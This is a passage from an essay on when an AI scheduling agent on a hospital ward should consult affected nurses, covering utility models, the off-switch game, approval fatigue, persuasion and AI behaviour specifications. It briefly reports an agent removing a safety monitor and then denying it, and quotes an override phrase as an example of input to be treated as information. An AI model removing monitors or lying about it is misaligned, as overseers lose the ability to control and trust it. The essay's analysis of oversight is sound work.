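Computer scientists have mostly approached the problem differently, by working out when a system is unsure enough that it should ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

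LookOut was designed to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the outcomes have these invented values:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 18 percent, and acting is better than asking when p is above 89 percent. These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the program should be surer before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls. Mutlu was still teaching this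 approach as a choice to act, ask or wait at the University of Wisconsin in 2026.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to whether a robot should let a human stop it. In the paper's model, the robot wants to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

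Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). If she always knows whether the plan is good, waiting for her decision is worth 9, because she will stop the plan whenever it is bad. If the robot becomes 99 percent confident, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so the advantage of waiting falls from 2 to 0.2, and it disappears at complete certainty.

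Human error can make acting at once the better choice. If the human makes the wrong call 5 percent of the time, waiting is still better when the robot is 90 percent confident (8.45 against 7 for acting), but acting is better when it is 99 percent confident (9.7 against about 9.4 for waiting). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

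Later work extends the analysis to other kinds of belief and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's best choice always depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. That uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer.

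These models give an agent a good reason to ask when it is unsure, but they don't establish when it should seek buy-in, partly because the only human in them is the person whose goals the agent serves. Asking her is a request for clarification or authorization. The models include nobody like the nurses, who are neither the agent's principal nor able to switch it off. An agent following these models would publish the new rota without consulting the nurses if it were 99 percent sure the manager wanted it.

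The models also leave out the voice effect, because in them the only benefit of asking is the information in the answer. Adding the nurses' reactions to the things the agent is unsure about would help only when the agent can't predict those reactions. If the agent already knows that half the nurses will work around a rota nobody showed them, it has little to learn from asking but still has a strong reason to ask. As agents become more accurate, they will have less reason to ask out of uncertainty, but the need to win acceptance may not diminish.

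### The expected value of consulting

A rule must therefore account for both effects of consultation. Let q be the probability that the fix is right, and let a be the probability that people adopt it if it is right. The fix succeeds only if both happen, which has probability q × a. Success brings a gain V, failure brings a loss L, and consulting reduces the payoff by C. The subscript 0 marks values without consultation, and 1 marks values with it.

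Without consultation, the expected value of the change is

q₀a₀V − (1 − q₀a₀)L, which equals q₀a₀(V + L) − L.

With consultation, it is

q₁a₁(V + L) − L − C.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the rule. The agent should consult if

(q₁a₁ − q₀a₀)(V + L) > C.

The agent multiplies how much consulting would raise the chance of success by how much better success would be than failure. It consults if the result is greater than the downside of consulting. The table applies this rule to the rota and the log format, using invented figures.

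| | Rota | Log format |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the fix is right, without and with consultation | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.97 and 0.975 |
| Chance people adopt it, without and with consultation | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Chance of success, without and with consultation | 0.475 and 0.776 | 0.951 and 0.965 |
| Gain from success | $20,000 | $500 |
| Loss from failure | $10,000 | $100 |
| Benefit of consulting | About $9,030 | About $9 |
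| Cost of consulting | $1,360 | $200 |
| What the agent should do | Consult | Notify |

In the rota example, saving 40 hours of overtime a month at $60 an hour comes to $20,000 in a little over eight months. The loss might include the cost of temporary staff, the work of restoring the old rota and the risk that a nurse quits. The cost of consulting is 15 minutes for each of the 12 nurses and an hour for the manager, at $40 an hour, plus 20 hours of overtime during a two-week wait.

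Almost all of the benefit of consulting the nurses comes from acceptance. If consulting them made the rota more accurate but no more acceptable, it would be worth only $300, less than it costs. An agent that consulted only to reduce its own uncertainty would therefore publish the rota without consulting them and lose an average of $7,670 by doing so.

An increase in adoption from 50 to 80 percent is optimistic, given how small the average effects of participation are, but with the other figures unchanged, consultation is worth its cost if it raises adoption to about 54 percent. For the log format, even a consultation that guaranteed success would be worth only about $30, which wouldn't justify spending $200. The agent should still notify the engineers, since somebody may have a script that reads the old dates.

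The least reliable estimate is a₀, the chance that people adopt the fix if nobody consults them. If the agent guesses that 90 percent would adopt the rota anyway and that consultation would raise this to 92 percent, the benefit falls to about $1,120, and under the rule the agent should publish without consulting. An agent whose training rewarded finished tasks might well guess this. It would be safer to base a₀ on what happened after earlier changes, such as how many shifts the nurses swapped back, or to have the manager supply it.

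An organization may not want its agent to do this calculation for every change. Horvitz points out that designers or users can set thresholds directly, without working out the utilities behind them. A manager could tell the agent to consult people whenever a change moves someone's regular shifts, and to notify them of anything smaller. In effect, she would estimate the same quantities once for a whole class of changes, and could correct the threshold when it produced a bad result.

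### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that consultation leaves the gain from success unchanged, but the agent may have to make concessions that reduce the savings. With the rota's figures, consultation is still worthwhile if the concessions leave slightly more than half of the original $20,000. If they leave less, the manager would do better on average to publish the first version and accept the risk that the nurses reject it.

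The formula also treats all failures as equally bad, even though a dangerous rota that everybody follows could injure a patient, while a correct one that nobody follows wastes money. Suppose rejection costs $10,000 and adopting a wrong rota costs $100,000. If the agent is only 60 percent sure of its rota, raising adoption from 50 to 80 percent without correcting anything makes the expected result $5,400 worse. Winning people over does harm when the plan is bad enough, so an agent that is unsure of its solution should look for objections before it tries to persuade anyone.

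Another assumption is that each decision is independent of the others. If Lind and Tyler are right that fair procedures build long-term loyalty, consultation is worth more than the formula shows. But every request also uses up some of people's patience, and staff who get too many start approving them without reading them. C includes these effects only if whoever estimates it adds them.

Finally, the formula adds up money regardless of who gains or loses it. The hospital saves on overtime, while the nurse pays for new childcare. If the manager counts only the hospital's budget, the agent will correctly calculate what is best for the hospital but leave out most of what the change does to the nurse.

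### Duties, emergencies and trials

An employer sometimes owes people a say whether or not consulting them is worthwhile. Where the law requires consultation or a works council's agreement, the agent should seek it without running the calculation. It should also keep the employer's promises to consult. If the manager told the nurses in January that they would see every draft, the agent should show them the next one even if they are almost certain to like it. Consulting only the people who are likely to cause trouble would also break Leventhal's rule that a procedure should treat everyone alike.

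Emergencies fit the formula better because C includes delay. Suppose two nurses call in sick at 6 p.m. for a night shift that starts at 9. If each further hour without a replacement carries a 2 percent chance of harm that the hospital values at $500,000, waiting an hour has an expected cost of $10,000, which is more than the benefit of consulting on the rota. The agent should fill the shift from the on-call list and tell people afterward, if its scope of autonomy covers this.

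Urgency justifies only the part of a change that is urgent. The agent has to fill tonight's shift, but it doesn't need to rearrange the rest of the month without asking. This resembles Horvitz's advice that an uncertain system should often do less but do it correctly, to avoid mistakes that are hard to undo. An agent also risks creating its own emergencies by starting late. The need for next month's rota is predictable, which is partly why the German hospital operator's appeal to patients' safety failed. The manager can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what counts as an emergency.

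A trial lowers the cost of failure, so it also lowers the value of consulting first. Suppose the ward tries the new rota for two weeks, and a failed trial costs $1,000 instead of $10,000. Using the earlier figures, the agent's four options have these expected values:

| | Without consultation | With consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent change | $4,250 | $11,920 |
| Two-week trial first | $8,975 | $13,936 |

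Consulting adds about $7,700 without a trial and still adds about $5,000 with one. In this example, the best option is to do both. For a cheaper change, a trial could easily make consultation unnecessary, because people can object once they have seen the effects. The agent would have to tell them that it is a trial and when it ends.

An agent may also misjudge what is reversible. It can restore the old rota with one command, but a nurse who gave up her daughter's nursery place to fit the new rota may not get it back. The test should be whether the people affected can return to where they were, and the agent often can't know this without asking them.

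### People who cannot resist

The formula's worst fault is that it can rule out consulting people because they have no power to reject a change. If all 12 nurses are on probation and afraid of losing their jobs, they will work whatever rota they get, so the chance of adoption is 98 percent without consultation and 99 percent with it. If the other figures stay the same, the benefit of consulting falls from $9,030 to about $880. That is less than the $1,360 cost, so an agent following the formula would not consult them. The rota does the same damage to their childcare as before, but they lose their say because they are afraid to object.

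The Vroom–Yetton model has a similar gap. Its four acceptance rules apply only if acceptance is doubtful, so they leave out people who have to obey, whose acceptance is taken for granted. An agent using either method would give the most attention to the people who can cause the most trouble and would rarely contact those with the least say, whom Ziems and colleagues recommend looking for.

One fix is to count harm to the nurses in its own right. If there is an even chance that consultation would reveal $3,000 of avoidable harm to them, the expected benefit of consulting rises by $1,500 to about $2,380, and the agent should consult. But someone has to put a dollar value on the harm, and an employer has a reason to set it low. The agent also may not know about the harm until it asks.

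A cruder repair, which requires no price, is for the agent to estimate a₀ as the share of people who would accept the change if they could refuse it without penalty. For nurses on probation, that share might be 50 percent, as on any other ward, so the agent would consult them. The result would no longer predict what the hospital gains from consultation, so a manager who adopted this version would be accepting some loss for the sake of fairness.

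Neither repair gives a voice to people who can't answer. A sedated patient can't comment on a rota or work around it, however badly it affects her care. Her protection has to come from limits the agent may not trade away, such as minimum staffing levels, and from nurses willing to say that Thursday night looks unsafe.

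## How an agent can consult people, and how consultation fails

Asking the nurses about a draft rota is itself an action that can do harm. It takes up staff time and gives away information, and the agent can't undo that disclosure as it could a rota change. A nurse who sees a draft without her early shifts will conclude that somebody wants to move her, even if the manager rejects the draft the next day. Asking who would mind working with another team could reveal a confidential plan to merge two wards.

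Permission to change the rota doesn't automatically include permission to discuss it. The agent should ask the manager whom it may consult, what it may show them and what is confidential. She can answer once for a whole class of changes, so the agent doesn't need to check before every message.

### Who should ask

The agent can consult the nurses most quickly by messaging them itself. Within minutes, it can show each nurse her own shifts, ask a follow-up question and try another version of the rota. This works well for factual questions, such as which days she can't work. It works less well for a painful change, because the nurse may want a person to acknowledge what she is giving up, and because private messages prevent the nurses from hearing each other's reasons.

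The manager can also consult the nurses herself, using the agent's draft. This is probably better if someone has to move to permanent nights, since the manager can offer something in return and has to answer for the decision. The agent can prepare the figures and a list of who loses what. But consulting the nurses takes the manager's time, and they may be less frank with the person who writes their appraisals.

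A third possibility is a standing forum, such as four nurses who meet every two weeks. Reinventing Organizations Wiki's *Decision Making*, a guide to self-managed workplaces, mentions organizations where a circle of representatives gives advice on behalf of everyone. A forum can settle a general question once, such as how much notice a shift change requires, so the agent doesn't have to raise it 30 times a month. The forum can make the decision only if the manager has given it that power. It won't know about one nurse's childcare, so the agent or the manager still has to ask the people who stand to lose most.

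### The steps of a consultation

The agent must first find out who is affected. Comparing the old and new rotas will identify the nurses whose shifts change, but not the physiotherapist who plans her sessions around the early shift. The agent should therefore also ask the manager and the nurses who else the change affects. Wikipedia's bot policy, which governs programs that edit the encyclopedia automatically, warns that agreement among a few people on a little-read page has often caused controversy once the wider community noticed it.

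The agent should explain the problem before it presents a solution. Nurses who see only a finished rota can accept it or object to it. If they first hear that most of the overtime falls on Thursday nights, one of them may be able to explain why.

People also need to know what is still open, who will decide and when. The wording of the question affects which objections they raise. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) advises working group chairs at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. A chair who asks whether everyone is OK with choice A will hear from everybody who preferred something else. Asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" is more likely to bring out only the serious problems, and the chair should then ask for reasons. On a ward, that question may draw out too few objections, because a nurse who is used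 to putting up with things will say she can live with almost anything.

The agent's message to one nurse might read:

> I am the ward's scheduling agent, an AI system. Overtime has averaged 90 hours a month since September, mostly on Thursday nights, and the ward manager wants to reduce it. She has asked me to show you a draft rota for March that would save about 40 hours. In the draft, your Monday and Tuesday early shifts become late shifts, and your weekends stay the same. The minimum staffing levels can't change, but who works which shift still can. Are there any shifts here that you couldn't work, or that would cause you serious difficulty? Does anything about the rota look unsafe? You don't have to give private details. Please reply by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 12, to me or directly to the manager, who will read every reply. She will decide by Tuesday, and I will then send everyone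 the final rota with her reasons. If you think she has made a mistake, you can ask the head of nursing to review it.

The message shows the nurse how the rota changes her own shifts, whereas Boston families didn't see how their district's plan would affect them until it was settled. The message also doesn't call the rota optimal, because people react badly when a confident leader asks for their views too late.

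The agent should record each objection in the nurse's own words, along with what it checked and what the manager decided. An objection stays open until somebody answers it. Resnick applies this even to objections from people who have given up arguing or left the discussion, because their silence doesn't fix the problem they raised.

The manager then changes the plan or keeps it, and gives her reasons. The agent can draft the reasons, but it shouldn't judge objections to its own rota. For example, she might restore the Monday early shifts because the nurse can't collect her child, and refuse another nurse's request for every Friday off because three colleagues would have to cover. The report back should go to everyone, including those who didn't reply, and leave out the private details. Finally, the appeal should go to a person who didn't make the decision, not back to the agent.

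### The advice process, rough consensus and bot approval

Several human institutions already work in roughly this way. They differ mainly in the test a proposal has to pass.

| Institution | Who decides | Test | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice process at AES, an energy company | Usually whoever noticed the problem or is most affected by it | The decision-maker has sought advice from affected people and experts, and has considered it | Advise, but not block |
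| Rough consensus at the IETF | The working group, with the chair judging whether it has reached consensus | The group has addressed every objection, though it need not have accommodated every one | Hold up the decision until the group answers, then appeal |
| Bot approval on Wikipedia | A group of experienced editors | The task is harmless and useful and has community consensus, and the bot normally passes a trial | Comment on the request before the group decides |

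The AES process is the most permissive. *Make Better Decisions with the Advice Process* (Minnaar, 2017) quotes Dennis Bakke, who introduced the process at AES. The decision-maker must seek advice from more people on bigger issues, up to the board of directors for the most important. The decision-maker then has an "unquestioned right" to act, but bears a disproportionate share of the responsibility for the result. *What is the Advice Process?*, a staff guide from the software consultancy Equal Experts, also stresses that the aim is not consensus.

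Bakke thought the decisions were at least as good as those under conventional management, but he was judging his own invention. He admitted that people at AES didn't always seek advice outside their own unit, and sometimes gave their advisers sloppy information. Little of the system seems to have survived at AES since he left in 2002.

An agent would also weaken the advice process because that process relies partly on reciprocity. Reinventing Organizations Wiki explains that colleagues have a reason to take each other seriously, since someone who gives advice this morning may need it this afternoon. An agent doesn't need its colleagues to return the favor, and it can't bear responsibility for the result. On the ward, the agent should gather the advice and the manager should decide.

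Rough consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people are on each side. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a protocol, but there is no consensus because nobody has answered a few participants who warn that it will congest the network. In another, an objector who has already had a proper answer recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat his demand. The chair asks each of them for new information, gets none, and may still declare rough consensus. Resnick was describing an ideal, and wrote partly because he thought the IETF was drifting toward majority voting.

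An agent could keep the list of open objections very well. But engineers can set aside an objection that is only a matter of taste, and much of what nurses object to would look like taste to an engineer. For example, a late shift that makes a nurse miss dinner with her children has no technical flaw. The test works best for claims about safety and workload, so the manager needs another way to weigh personal losses.

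Wikipedia's bots are the closest comparison to an AI agent at work, since they are software that acts quickly in a place many people share. The policy treats sound code and community support as separate requirements. This is most explicit for bots with administrators' powers, where people discuss the task and review the program separately. Even a correct edit may lack support. Edits that change a page's code but not what readers see are sometimes among the most controversial, partly because they fill editors' watchlists with changes that aren't worth reviewing.

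Some of the other rules would transfer easily to a hospital. Without explicit approval, a bot normally makes no more than 20 edits a minute, and it should run slowly enough for people to review its work unless the task is urgent. The approvals group can quickly approve simple, uncontroversial tasks, but a completely new task usually requires a new request. The human operator must repair any damage the bot does and answer questions about it, and shouldn't reply from the bot's account. A ward could apply that last rule to complaints, even if it let the agent answer routine questions.

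### Sham consultation

Consultation is a sham if no reply could change the decision, and people who notice may show Folger's frustration effect, in which they find the decision less fair than if they had never been asked. An agent can thank 12 nurses for their advice and publish the same rota a minute later. Colleagues who spend time together may find this harder to do. Bakke believed that asking for advice brings two people so close that it becomes nearly impossible to ignore what the adviser says.

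Nurses get a new rota every month, and will notice if an agent asks for their comments after it has decided and never changes anything. An employer may still be tempted to allow this, because students in the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley thought a procedure fairer even if they spoke only after the decision. Those students, however, had no reason to expect another round.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to write down, before it asks, which parts of the plan could change and what kind of reply would change them. If it can't name any, it should send a notification instead. The manager can also review the records of past consultations. If 20 in a row changed nothing, either the agent's drafts were very good or it should have stopped consulting people on plans like these.

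### Approval fatigue

The best figures on how people respond to frequent requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That alone doesn't prove users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

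An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

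Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with that check, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't hurt their own projects. People might be more careful with their own code, but outside the experiment, 62 percent of users had at some point either switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

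Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also find it easier to judge a whole plan than a fragment of one. This favors showing the nurses one rota a month over asking them about 30 separate changes to it. The agent can put minor changes in a weekly summary and let people opt out of it, as Wikipedia encourages bot operators to do with non-critical messages.

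The comparison with the ward is imperfect because Claude Code's users authorize actions as principals, while the nurses give their views as affected parties. A nurse also has a strong reason to read a message about her own Mondays, and she would get the 50 requests over weeks instead of in one sitting. Anthropic's remedy carries over only in part, since an automated check can stop an agent from publishing an unsafe rota but can't agree to a late shift on a nurse's behalf.

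### Capture by the loudest, and endless delay

The most vocal people, or those on the right committee, can take over a consultation. In the early days of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, editors complained that it chose its own members and gave the community too little say, according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost. In May 2007 one editor proposed abolishing the group as a self-enforcing bureaucracy. It survived and tried open membership, but the trial ended the following February, after a self-nominated member had rushed through a bot's approval. Under Wikipedia's current policy, the community approves members. A ward's nurses could elect the forum's members for limited terms, with a seat for night staff.

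Resnick recommends counting issues instead of people so that loud voices don't dominate, and language models make this more important. A nurse with an AI assistant can send 20 eloquent objections in the time it once took to write one, so the manager can't learn much about how strongly anyone objects from the length and number of complaints. The agent can group the 20 messages under the one problem they describe. But the number of people matters when they object to a loss. If nine nurses would lose their free Fridays, the agent should count nine losses, even if they all use the same words. The agent should also contact nurses who stand to lose a lot but haven't replied, since they may be busy or afraid.

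The opposite danger is that consultation never ends. Resnick points out that if a decision requires everyone's agreement, one stubborn person can stop it by repeatedly saying no. A deadline and a named decision-maker prevent this, provided the manager actually decides. If she doesn't, the agent could let its proposal expire, as Wikipedia's approvals group does with stale requests. Letting it expire avoids treating silence as permission, but it favors whoever likes the old rota.

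Self-managed organizations try to avoid delay by lowering the standard a decision has to meet. The Reinventing Organizations Wiki describes adopting any workable solution that won't make things worse, rather than waiting for a better one, because people can revisit it at any time. For a rota, that could mean a two-week trial. If a crisis forces someone to suspend consultation, the guide recommends openly stating the scope and duration of the emergency powers, then making sure they end.

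### Agreement won by persuasion

An agent that writes well may get the nurses to accept a bad rota. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 percent of the cases where the two differed. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. A scheduling agent would have far more information about the nurses, including years of leave requests.

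A more persuasive model can also be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

Both studies concerned political and social opinions, which may be easier to shift than a nurse's view of her own working hours. She knows when her child's nursery closes, and an agent can't persuade her otherwise. She is easier to persuade about things she can't check, such as whether the agent tried every alternative or whether her colleagues are giving up as much as she is.

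An agent can also influence the result without making any argument, because it chooses the wording and order of its questions. Resnick warns that these can have "huge effects" on a show of support. Asking who is in favor first can produce more support than asking after some critical questions.

Buy-in is valid only if people would still give it after hearing a fair account of the plan. The agent should therefore send a plain comparison of the old and new shifts, the expected saving and the best argument against the change, and leave any advocacy to the manager. It shouldn't use what it knows about a nurse to choose the appeal most likely to persuade her. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution. The automated check on the company's coding agent doesn't see the agent's own messages, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

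A ward could test for this by showing half the nurses the plain comparison and the other half the agent's full message. If 50 percent accept the rota in the first group and 90 percent in the second, much of the second group's acceptance is due to the message. That might be harmless, because the message may contain a good reason that the comparison left out. The manager should find out what the reason was and whether it was true. With only 12 nurses, she would need to combine results from several wards.

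### Why simulated nurses cannot answer for real ones

Because of these difficulties, an agent may be tempted to consult a simulated stakeholder, which is a language model playing an affected party, such as the nurses. The model answers in seconds, can be asked any number of questions and can't leak news of a merger. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulated stakeholders at least keep the priorities of the people they represent.

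In the first experiment, three copies of a small model played the intake staff, the care provider and the scheduler of an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers expected the intake agent to give the most weight to waiting time, the provider to overtime and the scheduler to idle time, in each case relative to the other two. They checked this for each role under four conditions, 12 cases in all. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, in which they either saw only each other's scores or also exchanged arguments.

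| | Role's priority held | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |

The instructions describing each role stayed the same throughout, but when the clinic was running late, the agents' ratings were about twice as far apart after the discussion as before it. A hospital that simulated a staff meeting could therefore see its agents disagree even though the "provider" no longer represented providers. Moving the ratings toward their average by a fixed rule preserved all 12 priorities, but only because that rule can't change which agent gives the highest rating.

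In the second experiment, two somewhat larger models chose between ways of running an emergency department that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Boresta and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders. The smaller model picked the same option both times in only 19 to 26 percent of pairs, depending on its role, because it usually chose whichever came first. The larger model was consistent in 29 to 61 percent of pairs. It also always recognized an option that was better on both counts, which the smaller model did not always do.

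The study tested small models that run on local computers, and the strongest current models may hold a role much better. It also didn't compare the agents with real patients or staff, so it measured how consistent they were but not how accurate.

Better models would solve only part of the problem. A simulation of a nurse can account for her childcare only if someone has already told the hospital about it. Even if the model predicted her answers perfectly, the real nurse would have had no part in the decision. She also wouldn't have agreed to anything, so she would have no more reason than before to make the rota work.

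An agent can still rehearse with simulated nurses, much as developers can use them to test an agent before release. The rehearsal might show that a message is confusing or bring up an objection the agent hadn't considered. When the agent reports to the manager, it should present those objections as its own guesses, never as the nurses' views.

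## Writing consultation norms into specifications

A ward manager can tell her scheduling agent whom to consult, but she will not think of every case. When her instructions leave something open, the agent falls back on what its developer trained it to do. Several developers publish documents describing the behavior they are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and Microsoft has a draft code of conduct. These documents give much more guidance on when an agent should go back to its principal than on when it should consult people like the nurses, so a hospital still has guidance of its own to add.

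### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

OpenAI has published eight versions of its Model Spec since May 2024, the latest on October 29, 2026, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) required an agent to work within a scope of autonomy that it and its user both understand. Confirming every step would be impractical, so the scope settles in advance which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London. The agent lists the flights and hotel it intends to book, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks the user to confirm them before booking anything.

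OpenAI wanted agents to record the scope in a semi-structured form that a platform could check and enforce, and suggested a five-field record called ScopeOfAutonomy. The ward entries are invented.

| Field | Possible entry on the ward |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | The scheduling system and the ward's messaging system |
| latest_time | 6 p.m. on February 19 |
| max_cost | No extra spending on temporary staff |
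| tool_constraints | May edit the March rota but no other month or ward |
| additional_details | Keep to minimum staffing levels, and ask the manager before publishing |

The first four fields have no place to mention the nurses, so a manager who wants them consulted has to remember to say so in the last field, which is free text.

The agent must stay inside the scope even when leaving it seems best for the user. If it discovers that borrowing a nurse from the next ward would end the Thursday overtime, it may not borrow the nurse, but it should tell the manager and ask for a broader scope. Any sub-agents it uses must keep to the same limits, and every scope needs an expiry time, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything. That seems to have happened to the testers who approved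 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

In another example from the same version, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The agent can suggest ways to approach her, but "in no circumstances" should it message her on its own to resolve the problem. OpenAI also listed sending emails among the side effects an agent should control. So an agent that notices a nurse is about to lose all her early shifts may not ask her about it unless its instructions cover that.

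This is a sensible default, since a message to the nurse could reveal a plan the manager isn't ready to announce. But the nurse then gets a say only if someone with authority has thought of it beforehand. The agent can still suggest consulting the nurses. OpenAI told it to seek approval when a broader scope would substantially improve the result, and showing the nurses a draft could easily qualify.

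If the nurses reply, their messages have no authority over the agent. Under the October 2025 rules, text that reaches an agent through a tool or a quotation doesn't count as an instruction unless a principal has made it one. A nurse therefore can't get every Friday off by writing "ignore the manager's limits". The agent should still be able to pass on her warning that nobody working on Thursday can run the dialysis machines, because that is information. A hospital would do well to spell out the difference between information and commands, since an agent that is very wary of planted instructions might discard both.

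### Side effects on people who are not users

In October 2025 OpenAI also told agents to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse and that minimize disruption to people, including people who aren't users. If two rotas save the same overtime, the agent should choose the one that moves fewer shifts. Boston's officials dropped the goal of minimizing disruption, so a rule like this has some value even if the agent never speaks to a nurse. However, the agent can count only the disruption it knows about. A rota that moves three shifts may seem less disruptive than one that moves six, even if a nurse's childcare depends on one of those three shifts staying where it is.

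The 2026 revision changed how the rule works. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to exercise judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company reorganized the Spec around five of these values: being faithful to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, supporting human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms. 日本時事新聞 reports that care extends to people who appear in the work or rely on its results, which would include the nurses and probably the patients.

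At the same time, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the "root" level, where nobody can override it, to the "user" level, where a user can override it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the change, though he also reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference. On the ward, the user who can override the rule is the manager, whose own request disrupts the nurses' lives.

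According to 日本時事新聞, the new version requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This permission presumably comes from the user or developer, because they have authority over the agent. An instruction to "reduce overtime" would then not be enough to cover a rota that gives a nurse two days to find new childcare. The agent would have to describe the harm to the manager and get explicit approval. That would be a real improvement on silence because the manager would be better informed, but the nurse would still have no say. Many harmful rotas would not trigger the rule, since hospitals change people's shifts all the time and few would call it a breach of social norms.

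The rule about professional norms may do more for the nurses. If the manager has always pinned the draft rota to the staffroom wall for a week, an agent that publishes without a draft is breaking a norm, and it should at least ask her whether she wants to drop the custom. This would protect people who are used to having a say and who would probably mind losing it most, as Hildreth and colleagues' experiments suggest. But on a ward where nobody has ever consulted the nurses, the agent would have no such norm to follow.

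Two other changes affect how an agent should consult. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on the use of memories and other context. If a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. An agent that collects 12 nurses' reasons for needing particular shifts will face the same problem every month. The model should also state its assumptions or ask before costly or sensitive actions. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

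The new version also warns against replacing people's decisions with predictions. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, GPT may help a user think about what she would want on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as one she has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. The reasoning seems to apply equally well to affected parties. Even if an agent is 95 percent sure a nurse would accept a late shift, she has not yet accepted it.

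All of this describes intended behavior. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. It also reports that, a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Principals and everyone else in Claude's constitution

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue. The version of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (who build products or services on Claude), and users. On the ward, the hospital would be the operator and the manager would be a user.

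The nurses would be non-principals. Claude should treat their instructions as information, much as under OpenAI's rules, but Anthropic also wants it to treat them with decency and care. One test Anthropic suggests is to ask what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in Claude's position. Such a professional stays within her authorization and doesn't harm or deceive third parties for a principal. An agent that follows this standard would not tell a nurse that her shifts are staying the same when it has just changed them.

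The constitution's extensive guidance on objections concerns Claude's own. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it can raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. It shouldn't sabotage the task or go around its principals, and for now Anthropic asks it to rule out reporting them to outsiders without authorization. This supports the earlier advice that an agent ordered to keep the nurses uninformed should warn the manager and perhaps refuse openly, but not secretly tell the nurses. However, this guidance gives the nurse an advocate only if Claude has heard her objection and agrees with it.

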